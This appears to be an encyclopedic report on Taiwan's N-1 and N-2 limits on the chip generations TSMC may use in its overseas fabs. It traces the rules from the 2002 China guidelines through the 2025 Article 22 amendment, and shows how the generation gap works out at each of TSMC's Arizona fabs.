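# Taiwan's N-1 and N-2 limits on TSMC's overseas chip fabs

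## Chip generations and Taiwan's earlier limits on fabs in China

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. An N-1 limit would require its overseas factories to use manufacturing technology at least one generation older than the newest in Taiwan, and an N-2 limit at least two generations older. Taiwanese ministers and legislators have argued since 2024 over whether such a limit binds the company and how wide the gap should be. Meanwhile, TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown, reaching US$265 billion in 2026.

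Much of the argument is about the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on chips made in Taiwan deters an attack on the island or gives others reason to defend it. On this view, where the newest factories are located matters for defence as well as business, though people disagree about whether the shield works.

### Foundries and process nodes

A contract chipmaker, or foundry, manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, AMD and Apple own no chip factories (fabs) and send finished designs to a foundry, which builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Taiwan's government and the engineer Morris Chang planned TSMC in 1987, and the specialised foundry business took shape with it, according to *調查報告*, a March 2025 report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, on how chip technology reaches China.

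A process node is a named manufacturing process, with many hundreds of steps, for making transistors and the wiring between them. Transistors are the switches that do a chip's computing. A newer node fits more of them into the same area, and each one needs less energy to switch. Designers can use the gain for higher speed or lower power. TSMC says N2 is 10 to 15% faster than N3E, a variant of its N3 node, at the same power, or uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. Decades ago, node names roughly matched physical measurements, but no part of an N2 transistor has to be two nanometres long. Engineers group closely related nodes into a generation, such as N5 and its refinement N4.

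These gains matter a great deal for AI because the electricity supply often limits how many processors a data centre can run. If each chip does the same work on less power, the operator can install more of them. Chip designers also have few alternatives to TSMC. Only Samsung and Intel offer processes close to its newest, and moving a design from one company's process to another's means reworking much of it. In 2023, Lisa Wang's *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security* already described TSMC as a key supplier to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported that AI demand raised TSMC's quarterly profit to a record in the third quarter of 2026.

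The table shows each node family's share of TSMC's wafer revenue. The third-quarter figures come from 黃's *台積電財報* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from a TSMC results release (2026).

| Node family | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometre | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometre | 33% | 28% |
| 7-nanometre | 11% | 10% |
| Older | 23% | 21% |

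TSMC's newest node is growing fast from a small base, but the two process families before it still bring in 61% of wafer revenue. AI processors account for a good part of that 61%. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, use a process from the 5-nanometre family.

### What N-1 and N-2 mean

The N in N-1 and N-2 stands for the newest generation in Taiwan, which at the end of 2026 is N2. An N-1 rule would let an overseas fab make chips on N3 but not on N2. An N-2 rule would limit the same fab to N5. Both examples treat N2, N3 and N5 as successive generations, but where one generation ends is disputed.

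On that count, N-1 would currently reserve for Taiwan a node that accounts for 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and N-2 would reserve nodes that account for 41%. The nodes each rule covers would also change as TSMC introduces new ones. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reported from the company's October earnings call that TSMC expects volume production of its next node, A14, in 2028. Once A14 is running in Taiwan, an N-1 rule would allow fabs abroad to make N2 chips.

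### From a fixed limit to a generation gap

Taiwan first set technology limits on its chipmakers' foreign fabs because of China, which claims the island. In 1996 President Lee Teng-hui urged companies to be patient and avoid haste when investing in China. According to the Control Yuan, business leaders questioned the policy as soon as he announced it, and a debate followed about how to balance national security against company profits.

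On 9 August 2002 the Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) issued guidelines that let chipmakers build fabs in China on six conditions, which TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002) lists. The applicant had to be a Taiwanese wafer manufacturer. It had to keep control of the Chinese business and, in principle, invest directly. The parent company had to keep its intellectual property, and companies that moved old equipment out of existing fabs got priority. The Chinese fab could use only processes of 0.25 micron (250 nanometres) or coarser, and the applicant had to already have a 12-inch wafer fab in mass production in Taiwan.

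The 0.25-micron limit stayed the same however far the technology in Taiwan advanced. The 12-inch condition worked a little more like a generation gap. The ministry's draft of July 2002, which TIPLO's *Wafer Fab Investing in Mainland China Must Reserve Controlling Power* (2002) summarises, was meant for fabs in China that used the older 8-inch wafers. A company therefore had to move up to 12-inch wafers in Taiwan before it could build an 8-inch fab in China.

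Applicants faced two reviews, one by an examining group that decided on the investment and then one by an expert group that decided on the export permit. The July draft had provided for groups drawn from several agencies, with the economy minister as convener. The reviewing body under Article 3 of the guidelines is formally called the Key Technology Task Force, and national security agencies may sit on it, according to Lee's (2025) legal analysis, *Corporate Double Exposure*. After approval, companies had to file regular reports on matters such as technology, finances and sales. A company that withheld information or gave false information could lose its permit and its research subsidies.

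TSMC opened an 8-inch fab in Shanghai in 2003. The United States was uneasy about Taiwanese technology companies building plants in China. According to the Control Yuan, Richard Lawless, a US defence official, told Morris Chang and others at a meeting in San Jose that year that these companies had to keep Taiwan's security in mind.

The change from a fixed limit to a gap measured in generations is harder to date. It came after the 2002 guidelines and before 2015, and February 2010 seems the most likely date. domain-b's *Taiwan liberalises LCD, chip investments in China* (2010) reported that the government then eased its limits on advanced factories in China for makers of both chips and liquid-crystal display panels. The MOEA was certainly measuring the gap in generations by March 2011, when it scrapped a requirement that panel makers keep their Chinese fabs one generation behind those in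 Taiwan, as the Taipei Times (2011) reported. The trade news service CENS, writing before the rules changed in 2015, described a requirement that chipmakers keep their fabs in China two generations behind, which is effectively an N-2 rule.

In 2015, Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) narrowed the minimum gap between a chipmaker's process in China and its latest process to one generation. Until then, Taiwanese chipmakers could get into 12-inch wafer production in China only by buying a fab or taking a stake in one. *Taiwan to Ease Restrictions on 12-inch Fab Investment in Mainland China* (Liu, 2015) describes the plan the MOEA published that August, which let them build and wholly own new 12-inch fabs there. They could not borrow from Taiwanese banks to do so or cut jobs in Taiwan, and they had to propose matching investment at home. The authorities would allow at most three such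 fabs, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC's 300mm Chinese wafer fab wins approval*.

The government changed the rule for commercial reasons. Taiwan's exports had fallen for six months running, and Chang had urged the premier in July to allow wholly owned fabs. Vice economy minister Shen Jong-chin argued that tight controls had already made the display industry miss its chance in the Chinese market. The ministry also pointed out that TSMC had added 20,170 jobs in Taiwan and only 2,663 in China since opening the Shanghai fab. Those figures show that one fab using old technology had not hollowed out TSMC in Taiwan, but they are little evidence of how the more advanced fabs allowed under the new rule, which were close to the leading edge, would affect it.

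### The Nanjing fab

On 7 December 2015 TSMC (2015) applied to build a 12-inch fab in Nanjing that would make 20,000 wafers a month on its 16-nanometre process, starting in the second half of 2018. TSMC (2016) says it began volume production at 16 nanometres in 2015, so the company was asking to take its newest commercial process to China even though a rule required a gap of one generation. In August, Liu had interpreted the rule as allowing the previous node, 20 nanometres.

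The MOEA's Investment Commission approved the project in February 2016, for up to US$3 billion. To reconcile the approval with the rule, it set a condition, described by eeNews Europe, that TSMC could not move any equipment into the building until it proved that it had begun manufacturing at 10 nanometres. Although there was no gap when the commission approved the project, it measured the gap at the time TSMC would equip the fab.

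That choice of date let TSMC make chips one node more advanced in China. Under the earlier two-generation rule, Chang had talked of making 28-nanometre chips there. The one-generation rule would have allowed 20-nanometre chips if applied on the day of the application, but using the later date allowed 16-nanometre chips. A fab takes years to build, and TSMC brings out a new node every two or three years, so any N-1 or N-2 rule that doesn't specify the date leaves about a generation of leeway.

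The guidelines covered investment in mainland China only. They put no limit on a fab in Arizona, Japan or Germany.

### The 2023 list of core critical technologies

On 5 December 2023 the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which oversees science policy, announced a list of 22 core critical technologies. The list did not single out China. According to the Control Yuan's copy, six entries are military, eight concern space, and three concern agriculture, including the breeding of single-sex fish stocks. The digital ministry oversees three more, such as encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The last two concern chipmaking. One covers the manufacture of integrated circuits at 14 nanometres and below, together with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. The other covers advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory dies into one AI chip.

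A review council of 21 to 27 members, chaired by the head of the NSTC, decides what belongs on the list. Under the regulation that governs the procedure, *國家核心關鍵技術認定辦法*, its members come from government agencies, the defence and intelligence services, universities and industry. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, then puts the list into force. *Taiwan expands control list on core tech exports to China*, by Chuang and Ke, reported that the cabinet issued a longer version on 31 December 2024. The October draft had proposed ten additions, including the design of high-performance AI chips, and the 14-nanometre entry stayed on the list.

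The list has legal force through the National Security Act, which legislators amended in 2022 to punish economic espionage. Anyone who steals or misuses trade secrets in a listed technology on behalf of specified foreign interests faces three to twelve years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million (about US$156,500 to US$3.1 million), according to Daniel Nenni in *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead*. The crime requires improperly taking or using someone else's secrets, so TSMC does not commit it by running its own process in its own fab, whether in Tainan or Phoenix.

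Officials read the list the same way when it came out. Wang Mei-hua, then economy minister, said that she expected no harm to Taiwanese chipmakers and that the government had consulted them beforehand (Taipei Times, 2023). She also said that existing foundry investments in China would continue as before (Chuang and Lin, *Taiwan chip foundries' existing China investment not affected*). The Nanjing fab's 16-nanometre process falls just outside the 14-nanometre limit in any case. According to the Control Yuan, the National Security Act deals with stolen secrets, while other laws and procedures deal with overseas investment and with building plants abroad.

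The list sets a fixed line at 14 nanometres, as the 2002 guidelines did at 0.25 micron. Press reports have sometimes called it a ban on transferring technology to China, which makes it sound like a successor to those guidelines. N7, N5, N3 and N2 all fall on the same side of the line, so the list does not separate the newest node from the one before it, as a generation gap must. Any gap that binds TSMC outside China has to come from the rules on overseas investment, chiefly Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Statute, which legislators amended in 2025.

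## Ministers' conflicting statements and the 2025 investment law

Taiwanese ministers began speaking of a limit on TSMC's American fabs five months before the legislature amended Article 22. They disagreed about where the limit came from and who would enforce it, and the economics minister reversed his position within about two months.

### From a ban to "old-time rules"

In November 2024, Economics Minister J.W. Kuo told the legislature's Economics Committee that "TSMC cannot produce 2nm chips overseas currently" because Taiwan had regulations to protect its technology. He said TSMC planned to make such chips abroad in future, but its core technology would stay in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware, in *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*, interpreted his remarks to mean that the law limited overseas fabs to the previous generation.

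TSMC was not yet mass-producing 2-nanometre chips anywhere when Wu Cheng-wen, the minister who heads the NSTC, said on 26 November that mass production would start in Taiwan by the end of 2025. According to TechNode, he said TSMC could discuss making the chips overseas once it had moved on to a newer process at home. This condition amounts to an N-1 rule. Wu added that the most advanced processes and the research centres would always remain in Taiwan.

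It is unclear which regulations Kuo meant. The 2002 guidelines covered only China, and the 2023 list of core critical technologies did not stop TSMC from using its own processes in its own fabs. The general rules on overseas investment applied to Arizona and let the ministry refuse a project on national security grounds, but they did not require a gap between the nodes used in Taiwan and those used overseas.

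In January 2025, however, Kuo told a press conference, "Those were old-time rules. Times have changed." He said private businesses should decide for themselves, based on their technological progress. He added that TSMC was building in the United States to serve its customers there, and that 60% of the world's chip-design companies were American.

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* treated Kuo's January remark as the end of a ban and described the old rule as a lag of at least two generations. In November the same outlet had described it as one generation. The two-generation version matches the rule for China before 2015 and may have come from it. After the 2025 amendment passed, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* stated that Taiwan's earlier regulations had not explicitly required such a lag. This last account is the most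 accurate for Arizona. If it is right, Kuo had no ban to lift in January and instead changed the government's stated policy.

### Questions after the US$100 billion pledge

On 4 March 2025 TSMC announced it would spend another US$100 billion in Arizona, raising its planned total there to US$165 billion. C.C. Wei, the company's chief executive, said the money would pay for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. Legislators from the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, asked whether the limits that had applied to TSMC in China would now apply in the United States.

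One of them, Wang Hung-wei, raised the question on 12 March, during a session on a bill about sharing tax revenue. Paul Liu, head of the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, confirmed that N-1 would apply to the new investment. "We must safeguard our latest and most critical technologies," he said, while older generations could go abroad. Premier Cho Jung-tai said that companies investing overseas had to follow the relevant regulations, and that N-1 had consistently been the priority in his discussions with Kuo and Liu, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025).

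Later that month, another KMT legislator, Chang Chia-chun, asked Kuo much the same question. Kuo answered that Taiwan would stay one generation ahead of its companies' overseas investments, Taiwan News reported. He also expected companies to restrain themselves, saying, "They will not move their most advanced processes abroad." In January he had left the matter wholly to the companies, but now he said his ministry would refuse to approve the US$100 billion plan if it harmed national security or economic development. He added that the president's office, the National Security Council and the cabinet were each examining different parts of the plan.

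Lai Shyh-bao, also of the KMT, asked whether TSMC would become an American company, which Kuo called "impossible". Legislators from both the KMT and the governing Democratic Progressive Party asked whether Kuo had heard of the plan before TSMC announced it. He replied that "all government agencies" had known, but that he had not known the amount. TSMC had therefore made a public commitment to the United States before the ministry that would have to approve the spending knew the amount.

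Wu was more doubtful than his colleagues about what a rule could do. Chuang and Chen reported his view that month in *TSMC's advanced semiconductor know-how defies simple regulation, says Taiwan govt official*. Running a process depends on experienced engineers, and a limit on which node a fab may use does not cover everything they know.

### Which statements conflict

Kuo's and Wu's statements in November 2024 were consistent. Kuo said that TSMC could not make 2-nanometre chips abroad at that point, and Wu explained when that might change. Liu's promise of March 2025 is compatible with both, since a one-generation gap would allow TSMC to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona once a newer generation was running in Taiwan.

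Kuo's January statement does conflict with these. In November he had said that regulations stopped TSMC, but in January he said that TSMC should decide. The conflict made little practical difference at the time, because TSMC did not plan to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona until about the end of the decade, when it expected to have newer processes in Taiwan. The conflict would matter a great deal if TSMC, its customers or the US government wanted to bring that date forward.

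His March answers leave some doubt about whether he had changed his mind again. He may have been predicting that TSMC would keep its newest process in Taiwan for its own reasons, which would be consistent with letting companies choose. Liu and Cho, however, were clearly describing a requirement. The government needed a legal basis for that, and a bill already before the legislature looked able to provide one.

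### How the amendment became law

The MOEA had published its draft amendments to the Industrial Innovation Statute on 5 October 2024, five months before TSMC's pledge. The new Article 22 was meant to prevent the outflow of key technologies, according to Deloitte Taiwan's tax bulletin of 8 October 2024. Under the draft, companies would need the ministry's approval for large investments and for investments in particular countries, industries or technologies, and the ministry could fine companies that did not comply. The Executive Yuan would decide when these provisions took effect.

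The legislature passed the bill on 18 April 2025. Cho said the government would apply N-1 to TSMC's American investment. According to a United Daily News report, which Nenni's *22 Articles of the Industrial Innovation Regulations will be implemented* reposted in translation, officials conceded that the existing rules did not explicitly require N-1 for overseas chip investments. They said the new Article 22 could serve as the basis for imposing it.

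Press coverage presented the amendment as a law about TSMC. heise's *Now official* described it as aimed mainly at the company and mentioned speculation that the government wanted to quieten talk of the United States taking TSMC's technology. The October draft shows that the pledge cannot have been the original reason for the bill, though it may well explain why Cho attached N-1 to it in April. The legislative documents also address concerns beyond TSMC. Lee points out that their example of an investment the ministry could refuse involves malicious factory closures and capital transfers that harm workers.

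heise also expected N-1 to change little in practice. TSMC develops each process at its research centres in Taiwan, starts production in nearby fabs, and takes the process to the United States only years later, when everything is running smoothly. This keeps costs down, so the company had a commercial reason to follow the order that the government wanted to impose.

### What Article 22 provides

President Lai Ching-te promulgated the amendments on 7 May 2025. Under the amended Article 22, in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), a company must obtain the ministry's approval before it makes an overseas investment of any of these types:

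- an investment in a certain country or region;
- an investment involving a certain industry or technology;
- an investment that reaches a certain amount.

One of these is enough. For any other overseas investment the company only has to report to the ministry afterwards.

When a company applies, the ministry consults the other authorities concerned. It may then refuse all or part of the investment, or approve it with conditions, on four grounds:

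1. The investment has consequences for national security.
2. It would harm the country's economic development.
3. It bears on whether the government can honour treaties and other international agreements it has joined.
4. The applicant has broken labour regulations and caused a major labour dispute that remains unresolved.

Even after the money has left Taiwan, the ministry may order corrective measures if the overseas business operates in a way that meets one of the four grounds. In serious cases, it may order the company to withdraw the investment. This could matter for chips, because a company can upgrade a fab to a newer node long after the ministry approved its construction.

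Under Article 67-3, a company that invests without the required approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million, and the ministry may order it to correct, stop or withdraw the investment by a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the fine rises to between NT$500,000 and NT$10 million, and the ministry can impose it repeatedly. The higher range also applies to a company that has not met the conditions of an approval, or obeyed an order to correct or withdraw an investment, by the deadline.

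The maximum fine for repeated violations is NT$10 million in both the ministry's English translation and the Chinese text that the Presidential Office published, but a legal article that Nenni reposted puts it at NT$1 million. The October draft also set the maximum at NT$10 million, but its minimum fines were twice as high.

Even a fine of NT$10 million is only about US$310,000. In 2026 the ministry approved a single US$20 billion payment to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, more than 60,000 times as much. Such fines would hardly deter TSMC, even if the ministry imposed them many times. An order to withdraw an investment would be far more serious, but it is hard to imagine a Taiwanese government ordering TSMC to abandon a working fab in the United States.

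### An article without a generation gap

Article 22 does not mention chips, process nodes or generations. To impose N-1 under it, the ministry would first have to find that making the newest chips abroad affected national security or harmed the economy. It could then approve TSMC's investment on condition that the Arizona fab did not use a process until a newer one was in production in Taiwan, much as it had made the Nanjing fab wait for 10-nanometre production. If TSMC broke the condition, the ministry could set a deadline for compliance and begin to fine it.

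The ministry may take each of these steps but does not have to. It could use the same article to demand a gap of two generations, or to approve an investment with no gap at all. This is why the NSTC could speak of N-2 in December 2025 without any change in the statute. United Daily News overstated the law when it concluded that Article 22 would require TSMC to follow N-1.

Article 22 leaves the ministry to define by regulation which countries, industries, technologies and amounts require prior approval. The ministry could include advanced chipmaking, but that would only oblige TSMC to apply. Approval would still depend on the four general grounds. Lee describes the result as a discretionary system in which companies need to understand the government's national and international aims as well as the letter of the law. She worries that it could turn private companies into proxies for state strategy.

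### How much the amendment adds for TSMC

The older rule was based only on the size of an investment. A company needed prior approval to invest more than NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million) overseas, and reported smaller investments afterwards. After the amendment passed, Su Chi-yen, deputy head of the MOEA's Department of Investment Review, said some investments would now need permission because of their region or industry, the Taipei Times reported.

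That is a real extension for many companies, but it makes little difference to TSMC, whose payments to Arizona run to billions of US dollars and have always been far above the old threshold. The ministry could also already refuse these payments, because Article 6 of the older regulations on overseas investment had much the same grounds for refusal, including national security and economic development. It also covered infringement of intellectual property and damage to the country's image. Kuo was describing these existing powers when he told legislators in March 2025 that his ministry could block the US$100 billion plan.

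The older system lacked penalties. The amendment moved the main grounds for refusal from a regulation into a statute and backed them with fines. It also gave the ministry express powers to attach conditions and to intervene after an investment had gone ahead. These changes would make a generation gap easier to enforce if the ministry chose to impose one.

### A law with no start date

Most of the amendments took effect on promulgation, but Article 72 lets the Executive Yuan choose the start date for the two articles that matter here, Articles 22 and 67-3. In April 2025 the MOEA said it would revise the implementing regulations within six months and that the Executive Yuan would then announce the date, so the new rules could start at the end of the year at the earliest.

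In November 2025, Lee called Taiwan's system binding and described the ministry's new powers as already usable, but the Executive Yuan had not brought them into force. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) explain in *Investing In... 2026* that the NT$1.5 billion threshold still applied while Article 22 waited for the Executive Yuan, and that nobody had yet defined the article's "specific industries or technologies" or "certain amount". In May 2026, the legal article that Nenni reposted attributed the delay to the ministry's failure to issue the implementing regulations.

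No start date appears to have been set since, so as of December 2026 the article that officials named as the basis for N-1 seems not to be in force, more than a year and a half after the president promulgated it. The ministry can still review TSMC's investments under the older rules and could in principle refuse one because of the node involved, but it cannot yet impose the new fines.

### Approval in instalments

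TSMC applies each time it wants to put more capital into its American subsidiary, TSMC Arizona, and the Department of Investment Review decides on that amount. The ministry has therefore never had to accept or reject the whole Arizona plan at once. The government approved the first fab on 22 December 2020, when it was the largest overseas investment by a Taiwanese company in nearly eight years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan approves TSMC chip plant in Arizona* (2020). The sixth approval, on 2 July 2026, was for US$20 billion to build 12-inch wafer fabs and advanced packaging plants, according to CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026).

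| Approval | Amount (US$ billion) | Running total (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First three, from December 2020 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Fourth, June 2024 | 5 | 16.5 |
| Fifth, after June 2024 | 7.5 | 24 |
| Sixth, July 2026 | 20 | 44 |

The figure for the first three approvals is the total minus the later ones. The fifth figure comes from The Exchange Asia's *TSMC obtains approval for US$7.5bn investment*, which put the total at that point at US$24 billion. Since the July 2026 approval raised the total from US$24 billion to US$44 billion, the ministry cannot have approved anything in between. TSMC therefore did not receive approval to send more capital to Arizona until well over a year after its March 2025 pledge. When ministers promised N-1 in spring 2025, they were talking about applications they had not yet decided.

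In June 2024, before the argument began, the department approved the US$5 billion on the basis that TSMC made its most advanced chips in Taiwan, did its research there and kept most of its capacity there, according to Wang's *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment*. A technology lead was therefore one reason for the approval, but the department did not express it as a number of generations.

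Two months earlier, TSMC had told investors that the second Arizona fab would make 2-nanometre chips as well as 3-nanometre ones, with volume production in 2028. The department approved the money anyway, five months before Kuo told legislators that TSMC could not make 2-nanometre chips overseas. An N-1 rule would allow that plan only if officials compared the two countries' processes when the Arizona fab began production, because TSMC expected to have newer processes in Taiwan by then.

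The ministry is not known to have refused a TSMC application for Arizona because of the node, but this is weak evidence about how strict it would be. TSMC has so far planned to bring each process to Arizona after introducing it in Taiwan, so the ministry may never have received an application that broke N-1. Officials could also have privately discouraged one before the company filed it.

In September 2026 the economics ministry confirmed that its approvals since December 2020 still stood at US$44 billion, about a sixth of a plan that had grown to US$265 billion (Focus Taiwan, *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020*, 2026). TSMC may pay for part of the rest with money its American subsidiary earns or borrows, but any large sum it sends from Taiwan will need the ministry's approval, whether or not Article 22 has taken effect by then.

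## The two-generation principle and what it would permit in Arizona

At a session of the legislature's Education and Culture Committee on the space industry on 18 December 2025, Liu Shu-pin of the opposition Taiwan People's Party asked whether the government could keep core research and technology in Taiwan while TSMC invested in the United States. Lin Faa-jeng, a deputy minister at the NSTC, replied that the government reviewed its list of core critical technologies every year and followed an N-2 principle. He said that TSMC, for example, could export its 1.6-nanometre process only if it developed a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre process in Taiwan (TVBS News, *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards*, 2025).

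Tsou Yu-hsin, deputy head of the MOEA's Industrial Development Administration, described a case-by-case review in which the ministry examined TSMC's American investments for their effects on industry and national security. Tsou said the ministry treated processes below 14 nanometres as critical technologies that needed strict control of equipment and materials. The ministry is responsible for approving overseas investments, but Tsou is not reported to have mentioned a generation gap.

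### A new rule or a restatement

Press reports disagreed about whether N-2 was new. TVBS News presented it as the principle the government already followed. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* described it as a stricter rule that the authorities were considering in place of N-1. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* also called it a proposal.

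Ministers had promised N-1 for Arizona, so Lin was not restating their position. The only earlier two-generation rule seems to be the one for fabs in China before 2015. But N-2 was not a new legal rule either. Lin may simply have been describing the situation in Arizona at the time. N2 had gone into volume production in Taiwan that quarter, and the Arizona fab was making N4 chips, two generations behind.

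No official text appears to have defined N-2 since. In February 2026, when TSMC was considering 3-nanometre production in Japan, Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin accepted the idea and said that the most advanced techniques would stay in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *Japan could get TSMC's 3-nanometer chips under new plan* (2026). In July, after TSMC enlarged its Arizona plan, the MOEA said its priorities were to keep the largest manufacturing capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete technology industry in Taiwan, according to CNA's *台積電擴大投資美國 經濟部：確保台灣3個優先* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports much the same promise from a cabinet spokesperson. None of the three is reported to have specified a number of generations. Taken literally, a promise to keep "the most advanced technology" in Taiwan is closer to N-1, since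 TSMC could meet it by keeping only its newest process there.

### Lin's example on TSMC's roadmap

TSMC names its newest processes in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so Lin's 1.6-nanometre process is A16. The table shows when TSMC started or plans to start volume production of each node in Taiwan, and which family it assigns the node to. The dates for N2, N2P and A16 come from t.media. The dates for A14 and its successors come from *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (Chang, Chung and Huang, 2026).

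| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | TSMC's family |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | End of 2022 | N3 |
| N2 | Fourth quarter 2025 | N2 |
| N2P and A16 | Second half of 2026 | N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | A14 |
| A13 and A12 | 2029 | A14 |

A14 comes directly after A16, so it is one generation ahead of A16 whether A16 is its own generation or part of N2's. The 1.4-nanometre half of Lin's example therefore illustrates N-1, although he was explaining N-2.

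The 1.2-nanometre half of the example is harder to judge. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reports that TSMC first presented A12, together with A13, in April 2026, after Lin spoke. In July C.C. Wei called both nodes extensions of the A14 family. If they are, A12 is also just one generation ahead of A16, and the whole example describes N-1. It describes N-2 only if A12 counts as a generation after A14. Lin may have meant that TSMC needed both a 1.4- and a 1.2-nanometre process before it could export A16, which would make more sense of his answer.

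### Which nodes form a generation

The status of A16 affects more than Lin's example. Tom's Hardware describes A16 as N2P with backside power delivery, in which the wires supplying power run along the back of the wafer, leaving more room on the front for signals. TSMC calls its version Super Power Rail and intends it for processors that use a lot of power, such as AI processors.

TSMC groups A16 with N2. Wei said in April 2026 that N2P and A16 would help make the N2 family "another large and long-lasting node", according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. N2 was TSMC's first generation of nanosheet transistors, in which the current flows through a stack of thin sheets. In July 2026, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, Wei described A14 as the second generation and as "another full-node stride from N2".

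A16 could still arguably count as a separate generation, because it has its own name and backside power substantially changes how a chip is made. The first version of A14 will not have backside power, according to All About Industries' *TSMC Announces A14 Manufacturing Process for 2028*, so A16 may remain attractive for some AI processors even after A14 arrives. If A16 counts separately, A12 probably should too, because it adds backside power to A14 much as A16 adds it to N2P. A13 could stay with A14, since it is the same process shrunk slightly to save about 6% of the chip's area.

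Officials have not said how they would count generations. When the legislature passed the Article 22 amendment in April 2025, Tom's Hardware noted that TSMC would soon have two flagship nodes, N2P and A16, and that it was unclear which the authorities would restrict.

### The gap at each Arizona fab

The first Arizona fab started volume production on N4 in late 2024. TSMC has finished building the second, which will make N3 chips. In April 2026 the company expected volume production there in the second half of 2027, and by October it had narrowed this to the third quarter, slightly ahead of schedule, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*.

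TSMC is building the third fab for N2 and A16. Its start date is the least certain of the three. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin mass production of A16 process tech in 2H 2026* gives 2028, but TSMC has also mentioned the end of the decade. The table uses 2028 and assumes that A16 production in Taiwan starts on schedule and that A14 production begins there before the third fab starts.

| Arizona fab and node | Start | Newest node in Taiwan then | If A16 is its own generation | If A16 belongs with N2 |
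|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, N4 | Late 2024 | N3 | Gap of 1: passes N-1, fails N-2 | Gap of 1: passes N-1, fails N-2 |
| Second, N3 | Third quarter 2027 | A16 | Gap of 2: passes both | Gap of 1: passes N-1, fails N-2 |
| Third, N2 | 2028 | A14 | Gap of 2: passes both | Gap of 1: passes N-1, fails N-2 |
| Third, A16 | 2028 | A14 | Gap of 1: passes N-1, fails N-2 | Gap of 1: passes N-1, fails N-2 |

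Every fab passes N-1 on either count as long as the third fab starts production after A14 does in Taiwan, so under that condition an N-1 rule would not change TSMC's plans. TweakTown's *TSMC's 1.4nm process timeline accelerates, with mass production happening sooner than expected* cites a Taiwanese report that A14 could reach mass production by mid-2028. If the third fab started A16 production before then, the gap would be zero and the fab would fail N-1 as well.

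Whether production in Arizona would comply with N-2 depends heavily on whether A16 counts as a new generation or as part of the N2 generation. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that N3 production at the second fab would comply only if A16 were a new generation. The same is true of N2 production at the third fab. A16 production there would break the rule under either classification.

TSMC has given no firm dates for the later fabs. It was applying for permits for a fourth in April 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive. The July pledge added "four or more" plants, by Wei's count, including packaging plants. The wafer fabs among them are meant for 2-nanometre and newer processes. TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the eventual total in Arizona at ten fabs and two packaging plants. Most of the planned fabs would therefore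 use the nodes that an N-2 rule affects most.

Brown reports that TSMC plans to open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. Advanced packaging is on the government's list of core critical technologies, but Lin's principle, as reported, is defined in nodes, so it can't be used to measure how far behind an overseas packaging plant should be.

### Developed or mass-produced

The table counts a process in Taiwan from the start of volume production. But Lin spoke of TSMC "developing" a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre process, and development finishes earlier. TSMC plans to start risk production of A14, the trial manufacture before volume production, in 2027. TweakTown reports that the first trial runs at the new A14 plant in Taichung are expected in the third quarter of that year, the same quarter in which the second Arizona fab is due to start.

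If risk production is enough for a process to count as developed, the second fab could satisfy N-2 even with A16 grouped with N2, because the sequence would run from N3 to N2 to A14, putting N3 and A14 two generations apart. Compliance could then depend on which of the two events came first, possibly by only a few weeks.

Under an even looser definition, A14 could count as developed well before risk production. By July 2026 its test chips had reached close to 90% of TSMC's target performance, and customers were already preparing designs. Wei said that it takes five to seven years to develop a technology like A14, build the capacity and bring it to high volume, so TSMC must already be working on A14's successor. A rule that counted processes still in development would therefore restrict very little.

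If the government applied Lin's example literally, the two-generation rule would be similarly lenient and would permit every Arizona fab that has a scheduled start date. TSMC could take A16 to Arizona once it had developed A14, which it should do by the end of 2027. The third fab could then start A16 production in 2028 as planned.

### Approval or the start of production

The MOEA has to decide on an investment years before the fab makes any chips. In the Nanjing case, it allowed for this by measuring the gap as of the date TSMC would equip the building. Measuring it as of the approval date would make both rules far stricter.

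The first Arizona fab shows how much stricter the two-generation rule is. TSMC originally planned the fab for the 5-nanometre process, which had entered volume production in Taiwan in 2020, the year the ministry approved the fab. There was no gap at approval, so the fab would have failed even N-1. When it started production on N4 four years later, Taiwan was one generation ahead.

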